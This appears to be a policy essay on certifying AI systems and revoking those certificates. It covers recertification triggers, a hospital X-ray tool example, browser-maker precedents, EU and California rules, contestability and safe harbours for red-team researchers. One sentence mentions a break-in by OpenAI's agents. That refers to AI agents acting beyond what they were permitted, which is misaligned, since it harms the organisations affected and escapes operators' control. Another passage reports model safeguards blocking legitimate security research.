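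The hardest decision is which updates should require a new certification. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger one, and they warn auditors against overreacting. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Commission's *Recital 128* defines as a change that may affect whether the system complies with the Act, or a change in its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider described at the original assessment are exempt. A provider could describe those changes so broadly that almost no update would count, so certifiers should insist on measurable limits.

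Konrad and colleagues would require the operator to set its triggers in advance, name the person who decides, and record how long it takes to act after a breach. They rate five existing regimes, most of them American, on their readiness to revoke. None gets the top mark, and those for employment and criminal justice get the lowest.

### An update at a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologists' queue. Its certificate covers version 4.1 for use on adult patients in hospitals where a radiologist still reads every scan.

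1. *Notice.* The supplier tells the hospital and the certifier that it will release version 4.2 in 30 days. It has retrained the model, so the certifier decides that the old certificate won't cover the new version.
2. *Update.* The hospital would prefer to stay on 4.1, but the supplier has found a security flaw in it and must retire it. On the release date, the hospital's software compares the new model's digital fingerprint with the one on the certificate and finds that they don't match.
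3. *Suspension.* The certifier suspends the certificate and publishes its reasons. Version 4.2 runs in the background, where doctors can't see its results but the certifier can study them.
4. *Fallback.* For up to six weeks, radiologists work through the queue without the tool, and the hospital pays for an extra shift.
5. *Re-examination.* The certifier runs both versions on 1,000 old scans that are known to show a collapsed lung. Version 4.1 missed 60 of them and version 4.2 misses 50. But on the 200 scans from portable machines, which staff use for the sickest patients, misses rise from 12 to 24.
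6. *Decision.* The certifier approves 4.2 for fixed machines only. The supplier may apply again for portable ones when it has fixed the problem.

The fallback period has a cost, because patients lose the tool's help while the certifier works. Suppose a sound version prevents *b* delayed diagnoses a week, while a faulty one causes *h*. Suspension does more good than harm if the probability that the update is faulty exceeds

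*b* / (*b* + *h*)

If *b* is 2 and *h* is 10, the threshold is about 17%. The certifier should suspend approval if it thinks one such update in four is faulty, but perhaps not if it thinks one in twenty is. A hospital with no spare radiologists would lose more from suspension, so the threshold there would be higher.

### Certificates that software can check

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes digitally signed certificates that would automate much of this. Each would name the approved deployment and its permitted uses, and give an expiry date and revocation status. It would also contain a fingerprint of the evidence behind the approval, which would make any later alteration detectable. A hospital or insurer could look up a certificate's current status, and a public log would record every revocation. The triggers for revocation are serious incidents, inaccurate or incomplete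 evidence, changes beyond the approved scope and new regulatory thresholds.

The scheme is only a proposal, and its scoring rule needs work. Saparning defines the Risk score as the probability and severity of harm, but requires every score to reach a minimum for approval. Read literally, this rule could reject a system because its risk is too low, although high scores are presumably meant to be good. A fingerprint also can't show that the evidence was true when the supplier submitted it.

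Saparning would let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each end an authorisation, which makes a dangerous system less likely to stay in use. If each would miss a given danger 30% of the time, independently of the others, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if each also had a 10% chance of wrongly ending a sound system's authorisation in a given year, the system would have a 27% chance of losing it that year. Insurers might also end an authorisation to avoid paying claims. The proposal doesn't describe any way to appeal these decisions.

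### What browser makers did to DigiNotar and Symantec

Website security certificates are an example of a system in which private companies can withdraw approval. A certificate authority signs a statement that a digital key belongs to a website, and a browser checks the signature before it treats the connection as secure. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust. If a browser maker drops an authority, that authority's certificates stop working for the browser's users, including properly issued ones.

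In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue a false certificate for Google's websites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed that one and didn't warn the public. On 28 August a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Within about a day, the browser makers Google, Microsoft and Mozilla began withdrawing their trust in DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt by late September.

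The Dutch government had used DigiNotar for its own websites. Mozilla kept accepting the government's certificates until the government itself lost confidence in them. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week so that officials had time to replace the certificates.

Symantec was one of the largest authorities, and its case took much longer. In March 2017 Google's Chrome team accused it of failing for years to supervise partners that issued certificates on its behalf. Symantec called the claims exaggerated and misleading. After months of argument it agreed to sell the business to a competitor, and Chrome stopped trusting the last of the old certificates in October 2018, 19 months after Google's first proposal. The slower pace was partly reasonable, since attackers were exploiting DigiNotar's failure and nobody had shown that they were exploiting Symantec's. But browser makers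 also moved slowly because a sudden ban would have disrupted a large part of the web. A dominant AI certifier's size could protect it in the same way.

Browser makers could act quickly because they controlled the software people used and didn't need a court's permission. The same control made them hard to challenge. Symantec could not appeal to anyone above them, even though Google had announced its own certificate authority two months before it accused Symantec. There was some restraint, because several browser makers judged the evidence separately and Mozilla published the allegations alongside Symantec's replies.

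Revoking a single website certificate works less well. Browsers often accepted a certificate if they couldn't reach the service for checking whether it had been revoked, so an attacker who controlled the network could block the check. This is one reason the industry voted in 2025 to cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029. A hospital that relied on an online register of AI certificates would also have to decide in advance what to do when the register was unavailable.

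The closest AI counterpart to a browser maker is the company that runs a model on its own servers, because it can cut off every customer at once. Unlike a browser maker, it would often be judging its own product. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so revocation has to work through the operator, for example by ending a hospital's permission or insurance cover.

Suspension should therefore probably be easier than withdrawal. The supplier, the certifier or a regulator could each suspend a certificate for perhaps two weeks on published grounds. Only the certifier or regulator could extend the suspension or withdraw the certificate, and the supplier could then appeal to someone else. This would preserve most of the speed that stopped DigiNotar without letting one company make the final decision.

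### Four kinds of challenger

*Contestability* is the right and practical ability to challenge a decision before someone who did not make it. The people who might want to challenge one have different complaints and resources.

The supplier may argue that the certifier tested the wrong version or misread a result, and it usually has the money and information to make its case. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the audited company correct factual errors and add context before the auditor finishes. The final record would include the company's objections and the auditor's answers. Unresolved disputes would go to a process such as arbitration while the rest of the audit continued. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor could draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.

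People affected by a system are in a much weaker position. A rejected job applicant may not even know that a tool ranked her. Credit applicants in the US are better off because the law requires lenders to give specific reasons for turning them down. Konrad and colleagues rate credit highly on contestability for this reason, although the public usually can't see how often appeals change the outcome.

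A rival evaluator may have the expertise to recognize a poor test, but it may also want the first evaluator's clients. Outside researchers often have the clearest evidence of a flaw and no contract with anyone, but the supplier may regard their testing as a breach of its terms of service.

The job applicant wants someone to reconsider her rejection, while the researcher may want the certifier to withdraw the tool's certificate. If the law allowed only complaints about individual decisions, a hundred applicants could win their cases and the tool could still stay on the market unchanged.

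### What a working rule needs

A rule for challenges needs at least six parts:

1. *Reasons.* The decision-maker explains which requirement the system met or failed, and on what evidence.
2. *A record.* The evaluator keeps the test results, the exact model version and the supplier's replies, so that someone else can review them.
3. *Standing*, the right to bring a challenge. This should extend to affected people and to groups that represent them. Rival evaluators and researchers should qualify if they submit evidence that others can check.
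4. *An independent forum.* Its members took no part in the decision, and neither the supplier nor the certifier can remove them.
5. *A deadline.* Thirty days might suit a hiring tool, but an urgent suspension needs a first hearing within days.
6. *An interim rule.* Everyone knows in advance whether the system may stay in use while the challenge is pending.

Failing to give reasons can undermine a decision even when the decision-maker had the authority to make it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, discuss how OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The board had the authority to do so, but it didn't give employees and investors clear and persuasive reasons, so the decision looked arbitrary to outsiders. Pressure from employees and investors soon brought Altman back.

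### Withdrawal and appeal in the EU and California

Under Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, a notified body that finds that a system it has certified no longer meets the requirements must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. It may first set a deadline for the provider to fix the problem. It must take proportionality into account and give reasons for its decision. An appeal procedure must also be available.

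That article doesn't say who may appeal, who hears the case, how long it may take or whether the certificate stays valid during the appeal. A provider will probably find a way to appeal, but a patient who wants to challenge a certificate has no clear route. The procedure also doesn't help people the hiring tool rejects in Germany, because no notified body has to assess the tool. They can complain to the authority that supervises products on the market, and the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that high-risk systems influence.

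Notified bodies must also tell the national authority and other notified bodies when they refuse, suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate, according to DATUREX's *Art. 45 AI Act*. This should make it harder for a provider that fails with one body to quietly try another.

A certifier, or "notified body", can also lose its status. According to the European Commission's *Article 37*, the Commission can investigate whether a notified body is competent and ask the country that designated it to act. If the country doesn't, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself, which would be useful if a government protected a lenient national certifier.

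The Act also sets rules for the certificates that certifier has already issued. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36 Changes to Notifications*, the national authority must make the certifier suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. The others can stay valid for nine months if the authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no risk, and another notified body takes responsibility and finishes its assessment within 12 months. The authority can extend the nine months in steps of three, up to a total of 12 further months. This is gentler than what happened to DigiNotar's customers, but it depends on finding a second notified body with time to do the work, which could be difficult if the first was one of only a few that understood the technology.

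California's SB 813 doesn't yet have detailed rules on when a verifier loses its designation, what happens to its earlier findings or who hears appeals. The agency that is to write the criteria for verifiers could include such rules in them. Under the law, an audit isn't conclusive in court, so someone harmed by an audited system could argue that the audit was wrong, but only after the harm and only if they could afford to sue.

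### Challenges by groups

Cohen and Suzor argue that individual appeals are not enough to protect the public interest. A class action needs a recognised legal claim and proof of who caused the harm, and some courts won't hear a case about harm that hasn't happened yet. Lawyers may also turn down cases with low expected damages. Giving more groups standing would help only if the law set limits on AI that a court could enforce, so Cohen and Suzor also want the public to be able to contest those limits.

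They describe three conditions for this kind of contestability:

- *People can organise.* Groups need money, skills and formal ways to take part, with objective entry criteria to keep out people acting in bad faith.
- *Several bodies hold power and check each other.* In one of their examples, a drug company's chief executive must sign off before a production manager can overrule a quality controller. Such controllers also need protection from arbitrary dismissal, a concern that OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers raised in practice.
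- *Information comes from more than one source.* Cohen and Suzor suggest public incident reports, independent audits and a right to request information from companies, similar to freedom-of-information laws for governments.

In Australia's "robodebt" scheme, the government used an automated system to demand welfare repayments that many people didn't owe. Cohen and Suzor describe how complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, class actions, the ombudsman and Senate inquiries helped to expose it before a royal commission investigated. The case shows why several channels can be necessary, but it is also discouraging, because so many people had to do so much to establish that the scheme was unlawful. A group right to demand a review of the whole system might have stopped it sooner.

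Broad participation could allow well-organised groups to dominate, and a company might fund a supposed citizens' group to attack a competitor. Groups that bring a challenge should therefore disclose who funds them, as evaluators should.

### Protection for outside researchers

Outside researchers can supply evidence for these challenges, but developers can punish them for collecting it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Some researchers responded by studying less important problems or sharing findings only with friends.

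Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed its published rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would also protect researchers from losing their accounts. Because a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal when both ask a model for dangerous instructions, Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers' accounts, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

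Developers already run access programmes for researchers, but they choose who gets in. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved their chances of getting access. An outside body could reduce such favouritism, though a university might also favour its own staff.

Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, pointed out that a flaw in a model can affect every company that builds on it, so it isn't clear whom to tell. Someone who found that the hiring tool's underlying model penalised a certain dialect might have to contact the developer, the software company and hundreds of employers. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger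 group proposed a standard flaw report and a shared centre that would pass it on to everyone affected. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who also spoke at the workshop, presented a scheme that includes a process for adjudicating disputes. Without such a process, a developer could dismiss a report by saying that the behaviour was intended.

Progress since then has been modest. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, published a voluntary safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if others bring claims over authorised work. Anthropic is a HackerOne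 customer, but customers have to adopt the safe harbour separately. The announcement includes no promise that researchers will keep their accounts.

The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. The software company could therefore authorise tests of its hiring tool, but it couldn't stop the developer of the underlying model from suspending the researcher. Researchers would need matching promises from both companies.

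American law fills little of the gap. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne meant to build on a Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law. But disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) notes that the policy gives researchers no right they could enforce in court. The article examines ten state bills on frontier AI, including the laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, and finds no safe harbour in any of them for authorised security research that uses a frontier model. It also raises the concern that developers will respond to the bills by refusing more security-related requests. In July, commercial models' safeguards had already blocked Hugging Face's staff from using them to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

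An overly broad safe harbour could also protect someone who calls an attack "research" after the fact, or who publishes instructions that criminals could use. Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow disclosed rules of engagement and report flaws responsibly. Researchers who meet those conditions should also have standing to ask a certifier to reopen its decision, because developers may otherwise acknowledge a report without acting on it.

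### Appeals as a delaying tactic

A company could use appeals to keep a dangerous product on the market. Suppose the product earns $10 million a month, and an appeal takes six months and costs $1 million. If sales may continue during the appeal, the company gains $59 million by appealing, even if it is certain to lose. If sales must stop during the appeal, a hopeless appeal costs it $1 million.

The rule for what happens during an appeal therefore matters more than the number of appeals. If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, a suspension should normally stay in force until the forum decides. If the dispute is over a small difference in how the hiring tool treats two groups, the forum might let employers keep using the tool as long as a person reads every application it would reject. As in the hospital's calculation, a larger possible harm justifies suspension at a lower probability.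 American courts ask similar questions when they decide whether to pause an order during an appeal, including whether the appellant is likely to win and whether waiting would cause irreparable harm.

Two further rules would limit delay. A supplier that has fixed its system should go back to the certifier for re-examination, so that the appeal deals only with whether the original decision was right. A rival's complaint shouldn't by itself suspend a certificate, because competitors could then use complaints to block each other's launches.

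Suppliers also need protection from slow appeals. In the example above, a company that was right all along would lose $60 million in sales during a six-month suspension. Even a 30-day deadline can be too long. The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted only 18 days, during which customers did without the model. A forum with a month to decide might not have ruled before the order ended.
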